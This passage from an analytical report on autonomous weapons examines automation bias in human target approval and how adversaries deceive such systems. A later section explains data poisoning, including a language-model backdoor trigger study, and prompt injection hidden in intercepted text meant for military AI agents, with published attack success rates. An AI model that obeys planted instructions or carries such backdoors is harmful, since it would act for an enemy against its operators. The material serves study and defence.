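The first two claims rest mostly on proofs and measurements of the drone itself. The third depends on statistics, and the fourth on a commander's knowledge of a place that may be changing. If either of the last two fails, the proofs are still correct, but they no longer support the figure of 1 in 200. An official reading the case can see that another proof about the clock would add little, while trials with new decoys or a shorter time window might add a lot.

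Developers can also write an assurance case simply to win approval. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, an assurance case about safety, had missed the danger, partly because people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The best protection against this is independent reviewers with time to look for reasons a case could be wrong, and the Pentagon's test office now has fewer such reviewers.

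## Whether human confirmation prevents mistakes

Built-in limits can keep a weapon inside a permitted area, but they can't establish that it has picked the right object. Most proposals for human control give that job to a person, who must approve each attack and should catch the machine's errors. People catch some of these errors, but they also tend to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Under stress, they sometimes misread correct information.

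### What a useful check needs

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a guide with contributions from 49 specialists, defines human agency as the ability to understand a system and foresee its effects, to decide in time what to do, and to act in a way that changes how the system behaves.

Suppose the drone that hunts rocket launchers sends its operator a picture labelled "rocket launcher, 92 per cent" for approval. With only that picture, the operator can judge little more than the software could. A second sensor, or a report of where launchers were that morning, might reveal that the label is wrong. The operator also needs enough time to look, and training in the machine's typical mistakes, such as labelling a fire engine seen from behind as a launcher. The operator must also be free to refuse. If superiors demand an explanation for every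 refusal but never for an approval, operators will learn to approve. Someone who has approved 300 correct proposals in a shift is also unlikely to study the next one closely.

Requiring a "human in the loop" guarantees none of this. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the phrase sets no threshold for the quality of a person's involvement, and that its meaning depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only on the loop if the task is keeping a safe distance from the car in front.

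### How much a second check adds

Suppose the drone proposes 1,000 attacks, and 50 of them are on the wrong object. An operator who misses one error in ten lets five wrong attacks through, so the error rate falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200. The calculation multiplies two probabilities:

P(wrong attack goes ahead) = P(machine is wrong) × P(operator misses it, given that the machine is wrong)

The second probability is easy to get wrong. An operator may miss one mistake in ten on a random set of pictures but six in ten on the pictures the machine got wrong, because bad light and camouflage nets mislead people too. In that case 30 wrong attacks go ahead instead of five. As with two classifiers, the simple multiplication works only if the errors are independent. The operator will also reject some correct proposals. Rejecting 5 per cent of the 950 correct ones would stop about 48 attacks that should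 have gone ahead.

The machine can also influence the operator's judgement directly. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. An operator influenced in this way is no longer an independent check on the machine, even with a separate view of the target.

People may become worse at catching a machine's mistakes as the machine improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose engineers cut a drone's wrong proposals from 50 to 10, but the operator, who now rarely sees one, misses nine in ten instead of five in ten. Wrong attacks fall from 25 to 9. The better machine is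 still worth having, but it reduces wrong attacks less than threefold, even though wrong proposals fell fivefold.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery's crew. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, but got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired and killed both airmen.

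The British defence ministry's 2004 summary of its inquiry described several weaknesses. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery was still waiting for its communications equipment, so it had no direct link to its headquarters, where someone might have known that a Tornado was due. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

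On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, reconstructs the event in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby so that the launchers could not fire without a deliberate human step. When the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare them. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The crew expected to make another decision before firing and did not realise that the order to ready the launchers was the last human check.

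The crews also had to pick out a few enemy missiles among thousands of friendly flights. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. A crew that knows only that the system is highly reliable will trust such warnings too much.

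### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner as it climbed and received its civilian transponder code. But a sailor reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The Navy's investigators thought he had probably picked it up from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas because he had not adjusted his equipment to follow the airliner.

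The crew interpreted later information to fit the idea that an F-14 was approaching. One officer warned that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged him. Others called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, although the system's recordings show it climbing steadily. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after he first learned of the possible threat, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate that was not fighting gunboats, had concluded that the same aircraft was no danger.

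Aegis recorded the aircraft's correct height, speed and transponder code, but left the crew to work out what the aircraft was. Kahn and colleagues overstate what the system did when they write that it correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The system's large screens did not show altitude, so sailors had to read numbers from small displays and compare them over time to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

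Less trust in the computer might have saved the Tornado, while more attention to the computer's data would probably have saved the airliner. Telling crews to trust machines more, or less, would therefore help prevent one kind of accident and encourage the other. The machine made the first mistake in the Tornado case, but on the Vincennes people came up with the attack themselves, and a confirmation step can only stop attacks that a machine proposes. The Vincennes accident is strong evidence against relying on unaided human judgment under pressure, but weaker evidence about whether people can veto a machine's bad proposals. Hesitation can also be deadly. A year before the Vincennes accident, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, after its crew failed to defend the ship.

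### Friendly fire since 2024

Modern crews make similar errors. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American fighters, mistaking them for anti-ship missiles, and destroyed one. The Navy's investigation found that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The captain had a full staff when he approved the shots, but everyone in the room had the same confused understanding of the situation.

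The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 is much weaker evidence. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the US military's first statement, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean aircraft or ground-based missiles. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* suggested that a Patriot missile system was responsible, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the incident who suspected a piloted fighter. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, which covers events up to September, lists the loss as friendly fire. No official findings on the cause appear to be public, so it would be premature to call the case an AI failure. Toropin's *U.S. military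 explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that another American aircraft hit a US F-16 in the same region on 4 December, and that investigation is also still open.

### What experiments have found

Accidents show how a human check can fail but not how often. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, right or wrong at random, which the researchers attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants could change their answer after seeing the advice.

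People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. However, the figures include changes in response to both good and bad advice, so they measure reliance rather than error. Participants had also classified only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so it was reasonable for many of them to take advice.

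The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues is more relevant to military use. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against the picture. After adjustment for age, sex, skill at the task and views of AI, the cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the aid had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested, which made little difference to the civilians.

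This is encouraging, but even the cadets accepted about one wrong recommendation in twelve. That estimate rests on only 20 such errors, and the two surveys took place three years apart. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference, since the academy also selects its students. Each participant judged only ten aircraft, so the study didn't test how cadets would behave after a month of recommendations that were nearly always right.

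The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably misleading as a measure of distrust in algorithms. It seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, so a cadet who was already right and kept the answer would count as having rejected the advice. The calculation uses 516 trials, close to the 524 or so expected if every easy round with AI advice were counted (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of the rounds).

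Other experiments found larger effects. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, people made simulated decisions about using lethal force and then received random advice from an AI system. Their accuracy fell by about 20 per cent. They were more reluctant to change their minds about someone they had judged a civilian than about someone they had judged an enemy, which suggests that bad advice to kill may sway people less than bad advice to hold fire. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* examined fatigue in people looking for underwater threats. Automatic cues did not improve their performance when they were alert, and fatigue made them more confident in their false alarms.

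### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender. According to the officers, the software scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. The army had checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 90 per cent were correct. The officers said they approved targets in twenty seconds, which they used mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

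Checking the target's sex would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had inherited a militant's phone. The officers described both kinds of error. If a tenth of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake, that is about 3,700 people, and the check would have removed few of the men among them.

The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, also think the reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. But a written duty to verify targets does not establish how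 long analysts spent on them. Approval logs could settle the dispute, but outsiders don't have them.

If the officers' account is right, nothing forced the army to approve targets so quickly. The targets were people, often at home, rather than missiles seconds from impact. A team of 100 analysts could have spent 20 minutes on each of the 37,000 in about 15 working days. On that account, the short approvals were a choice about staffing and how much error to accept.

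Other armies have reasons to make similar choices. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using Maven Smart System matched the targeting performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Much of the reduction in staff may come from automating clerical work, which is harmless. But if the number of targets stays the same, far fewer people are left to notice a wrong one. In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) warn that software of this kind could greatly increase civilian deaths and still fall outside rules on autonomous weapons, because humans remain in charge.

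### Training, delay and better displays

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends reducing automation bias through training, design and organisational processes. The Patriot inquiry suggests that the training should include practice with false alarms. Airports already use software that inserts pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. An army could similarly insert wrong proposals into exercises to measure how often its operators catch the machine's errors under realistic workloads. Without that measurement, a developer who writes "a human approves each attack" in an assurance case gives no evidence of how much the approval reduces the risk.

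Another remedy is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the machine's answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 people judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from a system that gave wrong assessments. Those who made their own judgment first were more accurate. A drone operator could likewise say what an image shows before the machine's label appears. This would reduce the machine's influence on the operator, but both may still be relying on the same poor image.

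It also takes time, as does a simple forced delay. Planners of a strike on a refinery have that time, but a crew defending a ship against a missile usually doesn't. In the Tornado case, a short wait would probably have corrected the computer's mistake, but if the object had been a real missile, the same wait might have killed the crew.

Better displays add less delay. On the Vincennes, an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing would have contradicted the sailors who called out that it was diving. A drone's display could show the image beside the label, along with the next most likely label and the age of the information. A confidence score helps only if it is accurate, meaning that about 92 of every 100 objects scored as 92 per cent likely to be launchers are launchers. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs make people verify the output for themselves,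 and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

### Moving control from each shot to planning and command

If an operator has no time for a useful check, people can exercise control earlier. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that the concept of meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They propose "meaningful human command", which builds on the Prussian military tradition of mission command. In that tradition, a commander states the purpose of an operation, its limits and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. With an autonomous weapon, the commander would set limits in advance, much as American policy already allows.

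Unlike a crew under attack, a commander planning an operation has hours to think, separate sources of information, legal advisers and only a small number of decisions to make. In Kuwait in 2003, a planner could have worked out that almost every aircraft overhead would be friendly and asked for narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. Conn and colleagues make a related point about aviation, where investigators examine an aircraft's whole life because the main failure may have happened long before the crash.

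The proposal's weakness is that mission command depends on subordinates who understand the mission's purpose. A lieutenant sent to destroy rocket launchers would probably hold fire if refugees were camped around one. A drone would hold fire only if someone had foreseen the situation and the drone could recognise it. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines can meet some principles of mission command only in certain contexts. Commanders are also prone to automation bias, since they can accept a test report as uncritically as an operator accepts a label.

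DiNapoli keeps the term "meaningful human control" but wants people to establish it at several stages of a system's development and use. For a planned attack, an army can often have a commander set the limits and an operator with a fresh view of the target approve or refuse the strike. In close defence against missiles, the operator's check may add little, and the commander's settings then need the same realistic trials as the software.

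## How adversaries can exploit autonomous behaviour

An adversary who understands how a weapon picks its targets can deliberately cause errors like the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which happened without enemy deception. People can be deceived too, and remote control has its own weaknesses, so removing the human exposes a weapon to some attacks and protects it from others. Researchers have fooled many machines in laboratories, and both sides in Ukraine use decoys, but few published figures show how often an enemy has fooled an autonomous weapon in combat.

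### Why a predictable machine makes a good target

Suppose a gun automatically fires at anything that flies towards it faster than 50 metres a second. An enemy who learns this rule can send a slower drone past the gun, or send fast, worthless objects at it until it runs out of ammunition. The predictability that commanders and lawyers want in weapons also helps the enemy. An enemy can learn such a rule by watching the weapon, testing its reactions or capturing one. The unencrypted computer from the Zaporizhzhia petrol station attack gave Ukrainian investigators a chance to learn a weapon's rule.

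Knowing what fools a weapon's software is more useful to an enemy when many weapons run the same software. Suppose an enemy has 20 disguises for its lorries, each with a one-in-five chance of fooling a given observer. A disguise that fools one human crew may not fool the next, but one that fools a drone will fool nearly every other drone with the same classifier in similar conditions. The enemy can try all 20, keep the four or so that work, and raise its success rate from about 20 per cent to nearly 100. To do this, it must find out which disguises worked, which is easy with a captured drone but harder in battle, where a lorry may survive simply because no drone saw it.

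Engineers can also fix a shared flaw in every copy at once. But if an army flies 200 missions a day and takes ten days to notice a trick, retrain the classifier, and test the new version, the enemy can use the trick against 2,000 missions before it stops working. Human crews can start adapting on the first day, though the lesson spreads unevenly among them.

The Department of Defense guidebook on testing says most of the Pentagon's autonomous systems are likely to have weaknesses related to AI or network connections. It also says that there may be no operator to give incoming information a "sanity check", and that testers have few proven techniques for finding such weaknesses.

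### False sensor and navigation signals

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the timing of faint radio signals, which another transmitter can imitate. This imitation, called spoofing, gives the receiver a wrong position that looks normal, so a drone could leave its permitted area without triggering the monitor that enforces the boundary. Jamming is easier to detect because it leaves the receiver with no position, and the drone can then switch to another navigation method.

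The clearest evidence that false signals can misdirect a drone comes from a field trial. In 2012, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys spoofed a small helicopter drone at White Sands, New Mexico, by sending it false satellite navigation signals. The drone's software calculated that it was rising, so it descended, and a safety pilot had to take over. The drone relied on civilian signals, whereas military receivers can use encrypted ones that are much harder to imitate. Evidence from real operations is weaker. After Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, an Iranian engineer attributed the capture to spoofing, but American officials blamed a malfunction.

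False signals can also affect the camera that follows a target. *Banshee* (2026) reports experiments that used sound to interfere with stabilised tracking cameras. On average, the tracker switched to a different target in 79 per cent of trials across bench tests and flights. The rate was 60 per cent for an industrial drone in flight, whose software the researchers could not access. This matters for terminal guidance because a pilot may approve a truck as the target and lose the radio link before the tracker switches to a car.

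More autonomy can also make a drone harder to deceive. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that some Russian Geran attack drones now navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals that Ukraine can disrupt. The method works only where the ground still resembles the images, but it reduces a weakness that piloted and autonomous drones share.

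### Decoys and altered appearance

Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a field trial of disguise against a system that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was developing to detect people approaching a squad. Marines walked around in front of the system for six days to supply training data, and on the seventh they tried to reach the robot carrying it without being detected. It detected none of the eight Marines, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a small fir tree in front of him.

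The detector had learned what walking people look like, and these Marines looked different. A human guard would probably have noticed giggling from inside a box. But eight attempts are too few to measure a detection rate. Even if the attempts had been independent, the result would be consistent with a system that detects up to 31 per cent of such approaches. The Marines also knew what the detector had learned, because they had supplied the data. Scharre cautioned that the trial did not show what AI could do by 2023. Engineers can add somersaults and boxes to the training data, but they cannot list every disguise that people might invent.

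Recent physical tests show that printed patterns can also affect drones on the market. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested an umbrella printed with such a pattern against three consumer drones that follow a person, with ten flights for each. In six flights, a DJI Mini 4 Pro came within nine metres of the umbrella, close enough for someone to catch it with a net gun, but it never crashed. The other two drones, both lighter, crashed in six and eight of their ten flights. With so few flights, six in ten is consistent with a true rate between about 26 and 88 per cent. The team also reported that its best patterns succeeded in every run against tracking software it could inspect, but in those runs a person carried the drone by hand.

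Adversarial patterns seem to work less well from higher up. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) simulated printed decals on vehicle roofs. Against one image-analysis model, their pattern succeeded in 69 per cent of cases from 19 to 30 metres up, but in only 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. It had almost no effect on four standard object detectors, beating a control decal of the same size by at most 2.6 percentage points. In a physical test with die-cast model cars, the pattern failed in all 21 comparisons within the simulated height range. That result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 13.3 per cent, so it does not rule out the 12.1 per cent predicted by the simulation.

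Shrestha and colleagues also found that, on 24 test images, patterns made separately for each image succeeded every time, while a single printable pattern for all of them succeeded in 42 per cent. This is a reason to distrust dramatic pictures of fooled machines, because an army painting its lorries cannot make a new pattern for every angle from which a drone might see them. Work on camouflage has similar limits. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that wearable patterns significantly reduced detection by several models, but *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) explicitly makes no claim of physical stealth for its designs.

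Armies are trying visual deception in combat that may work against autonomous drones. Russian forces have painted vehicles in bold stripes, which could hide them from Ukrainian drones, although AI experts quoted in Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* said any vivid pattern would work only briefly. In November 2026, images appeared showing mannequins in military gear at fake Russian air-defence positions. Analysts quoted in Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) thought they were "likely" meant for drones that choose their own targets. Neither account measures the effect, and a mannequin might fool a pilot watching a poor video feed just as well.

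### Corrupted training data

In *data poisoning*, an attacker alters some of a model's training examples. The attacker may want the model to perform worse in general, or to behave normally unless its input contains a particular trigger. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a road-sign classifier that handled ordinary signs well but labelled more than 90 per cent of stop signs with a small sticker on them as speed-limit signs. Tests on ordinary images can't find such a flaw, however many are used, because none of the images contains the trigger.

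An attacker may need to tamper with very little of a model's training data. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models of several sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Making a model choose a particular wrong target is much harder, so the experiment doesn't show how much control an enemy could gain this way.

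No public case shows that poisoning has misdirected a weapon. DARPA's *SABER* programme page describes attacks on AI, including poisoning, as "theoretical" because nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. Armies still have a particular reason to worry, because they want to retrain classifiers on battlefield images and the enemy controls much of what appears in those images. If analysts label dummy launchers as real ones, the next classifier may learn to look for dummies. An army can reduce this risk by recording where each image came from and checking a sample of the labels against other intelligence, but this slows the updates it needs to respond to new disguises.

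### Compromised software and suppliers

An enemy can also tamper with a weapon before the army receives it, for example by altering a component or a software update. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons listed infiltration of the industrial supply chain among the causes of failure.

Attacks through suppliers have succeeded against technology that is not autonomous. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, an American software company, and that about 18,000 customers had installed them. In September 2024 thousands of pagers that Israel had rigged with explosives blew up in Lebanon, killing at least 12 people and injuring more than 2,700. The pagers show that a state can attack through a supplier in a real conflict, but no public case shows an enemy using a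 supplier to change an autonomous weapon's choice of targets.

The usual defence is *signed software*. The developer attaches a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the weapon will not run any program whose signature does not match. This stops an enemy from altering an update on its way to the weapon, but it does not help if the enemy has already broken into the developer's systems. SolarWinds signed the corrupted updates without knowing what they contained.

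An attack that alters targeting software is more dangerous without an operator, because nobody checks the target the software selects. An operator would help less if the same software also controlled the operator's display. An independent monitor from another supplier could still enforce limits on area and time.

### Hidden instructions to AI agents

AI agents built on language models read documents and messages as they work. The model receives this material as text, just as it receives its instructions, and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Attackers can exploit this through *prompt injection*, hiding an instruction in something the agent is likely to read. A drone's image classifier does not have this weakness, because it does not follow written instructions.

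The Pentagon's Agent Network will draw on intelligence, which often includes text that the enemy wrote, such as intercepted messages and captured documents. An enemy might therefore plant an instruction for an agent to read without breaking into any network. Richard and colleagues list manipulation by adversaries among the reasons military command is a demanding setting for agents. Agents may soon defend computer networks too. US Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire protection team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), and such agents may have to read files that attackers have created or altered.

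Published measurements come from civilian tests. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reports that hidden instructions succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25 per cent of cases, and in 8 per cent when another program screened the text. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3 per cent. At that rate, an enemy who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Newer models may resist better. No public account describes a hidden instruction misleading a military agent in combat.

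Human confirmation is a weak safeguard if the agent also decides what the person sees, because an officer who can reject bad options still cannot choose a good one that the agent left out. A stronger protection is to prevent any agent that reads outside material from acting on it, and to have a program with fixed rules check the agent's requests. But this would limit agents' ability to read widely and then act quickly, which is partly why commanders want them.

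### Baiting and saturation

An enemy may gain more by provoking a machine to respond than by hiding from it. The best combat evidence concerns wasted ammunition. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) reports that Russia sends cheap unarmed drones that look like armed ones on radar, and cites media reports that these decoys make up half of the drones in its swarms. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A defender who fires a $1 million interceptor at a decoy spends at least 100 times as much as the attacker. With Ukraine's $2,500 Sting interceptor drone, the defender would spend about $5,000 per decoy destroyed, even if half the Stings missed.

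Decoys work against human crews as well as autonomous systems, because a crew that can't tell a decoy from an armed drone must fire at both. An automatic gun may use up its ammunition before an officer notices the pattern, but software that recognised decoys could save ammunition. Suppose 50 decoys and 50 armed drones approach, and the software ignores 90 per cent of the decoys and 5 per cent of the armed drones. The defender avoids firing at 45 decoys but lets two or three armed drones through, which might be acceptable over farmland but not over a hospital. Such software would also give the enemy a reason to make its armed drones look like decoys.

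Provocation can also expose a defender's position. In June 1982, over Lebanon's Bekaa Valley, Israel flew drones that resembled attacking aircraft on radar. Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired missiles, which helped Israel locate the batteries and destroy most of them. People made those decisions, but a system that automatically switches on its radar when something approaches could be even easier to provoke. An army could make such a system wait for confirmation from a passive sensor, such as a camera, though the delay would help a real attacker.

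The most damaging response an enemy could provoke would be for the weapon to fire on its own side. An enemy might try to make friendly vehicles look hostile to a classifier, or to disrupt the signals friendly forces use to identify themselves. The experiments in *Banshee* show that outsiders can, in principle, make a tracking system switch from one object to another. But no public case shows an enemy causing an autonomous weapon to attack its own side, and accidental friendly fire is much better documented. No-fire areas around known friendly positions offer some protection if the weapon's navigation is reliable.

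### How well the defences work

A defence may stop the attacks its designers know and fail once an attacker adapts. Xie and colleagues tested software that raises an alarm when a tracked object moves unlike a pedestrian. It detected the patterned umbrella they used to attack a drone's tracking 61 per cent of the time on average, but only 3 per cent after they redesigned the pattern to avoid detection. A second defence's detection rate fell less, from 89 to 52 per cent, but it also raised an alarm for 66 per cent of ordinary umbrellas. An operator who stopped the drone at every alarm would therefore stop it more often for an ordinary umbrella than for the redesigned one.

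Using several types of sensor makes an attack harder, because a pattern that fools a camera may have no effect on a laser scanner. But Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR*, designed objects that self-driving software missed even though it combined the two sensors, and their attack succeeded over 90 per cent of the time. The tests were on cars, so the figure is not an estimate for weapons.

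Randomised responses could make it harder for an enemy to learn from observation. An army might assign each drone one of four classifiers at random, so the enemy would not know which one a disguise had to fool. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the most specialised patterns scored 54 per cent on average against the tracking models they were designed for, but only 4 per cent against other models. A disguise that always fooled one of the four classifiers, and fooled each of the others 4 per cent of the time, would work against 28 per cent of the drones. If it fooled each of the others 60 per cent of the time, it would work against 70 per cent. Disguises that work across models are a danger, because a less specialised umbrella fooled all three commercial drones, although the team had designed it for none of them.

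Random variation also makes a weapon harder for its own side to predict, and testers would have to examine all four classifiers. Varying patrol routes and search times causes smaller problems, because the rule for what the weapon may attack stays the same. No measurements of randomised responses in fielded weapons appear to be public.

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme tried to build defences against many kinds of attack. Its budget documents described existing defences as "brittle" because researchers had focused on individual attacks and tested their defences poorly, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). GARD produced new algorithms and free tools that DARPA (2021) says can test defences against known attacks, including poisoning. DARPA passed some of this work to the Pentagon's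 AI office in 2024. An official called the defences state-of-the-art but gave no figures for how often they worked. According to DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, attackers need less and less knowledge of a system and are becoming more effective against countermeasures.

DARPA's later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), looks for weaknesses in whole vehicles. It is building a *red team*, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and then drones. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, says earlier work focused too much on the AI model and neglected the surroundings, sensors, data and communications, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. The plan allowed about two years, including nine months of exercises with ground vehicles and a similar series with drones. DARPA's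 *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) requires the red team to consider effects on several sensors, including cameras and laser scanners on the ground vehicle and thermal imaging on the drone.

SABER addresses the main gap in the evidence because its tests are meant to resemble operations more closely than laboratory tests do. Its results do not appear to be public. The Pentagon has good reason to keep details of specific weaknesses secret, but it could still publish overall figures, such as how much attacks reduced performance and how much of that loss defences recovered.

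### When removing the human adds exposure

Supporters of autonomy can fairly reply that people are easy to deceive. In January 2025 Maurin, then serving with Ukrainian forces near Pokrovsk, made a fake radio call, supposedly from a trench whose status his side did not know. Within two minutes two Russian soldiers came out to check, apparently with a prisoner, revealing that Russia held the position. Maurin has since founded a company that makes decoys. He proposes that automated classifiers could be deceived in similar ways, but acknowledges that he has not observed this. In December 2026 Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* reported that Russian troops place visible dummy weapons near well-hidden real ones to mislead drone operators.

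Remote control also gives an enemy a link to attack. Besides jamming it, an enemy may intercept it, use its signals to find the pilot, or try to take over the drone. In 2009 American officials acknowledged that Iraqi militants had used $26 software to watch unencrypted video from US drones. The militants could not steer the drones. Encryption makes interception and hijacking much harder, but it does not stop jamming.

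Whether removing the human helps therefore depends on the type of attack:

| Attack | With a remote operator | With no operator |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with the radio link | The enemy can jam it, and may intercept it or locate the operator | The weapon needs no link, but nobody can recall it |
| False navigation signals | The operator may notice landmarks that do not fit | The weapon needs another way to check its position |
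| Decoys and disguises | People make errors, but can draw on context and may disagree | Every copy may make the same error until engineers fix it |
| False messages | A person may believe them | A weapon that accepts no messages is safe from them, but an AI agent that reads them is not |

Removing the operator gives the most protection to a drone that attacks a fixed target such as a refinery. The enemy cannot move the refinery, and the drone can navigate by stored images without a radio link or satellite signals. It can still miss the refinery or hit bystanders, but the enemy has few opportunities to change what it attacks.

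The risk is greatest when a drone searches for lorries in a populated area, because the enemy can change the appearance of the objects it must recognise and a mistake may lead it to attack a civilian vehicle. A person with a clear view and enough time could catch some of those errors, but someone approving targets every few seconds from blurred video might add little protection and would still need a communications link that the enemy can attack.

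An army could measure how removing the operator changes a drone's vulnerability to deception by using the same disguises and decoys against drones with and without operators, under realistic jamming. The red team would need time to adapt to each setup, because a single round of trials would miss the advantage an enemy gains from learning how identical machines behave. Testers would have to count wrong attacks, missed targets and lost links separately, since a setup that reduces one may increase another.

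## Autonomous sensors and counter-drone defences at home

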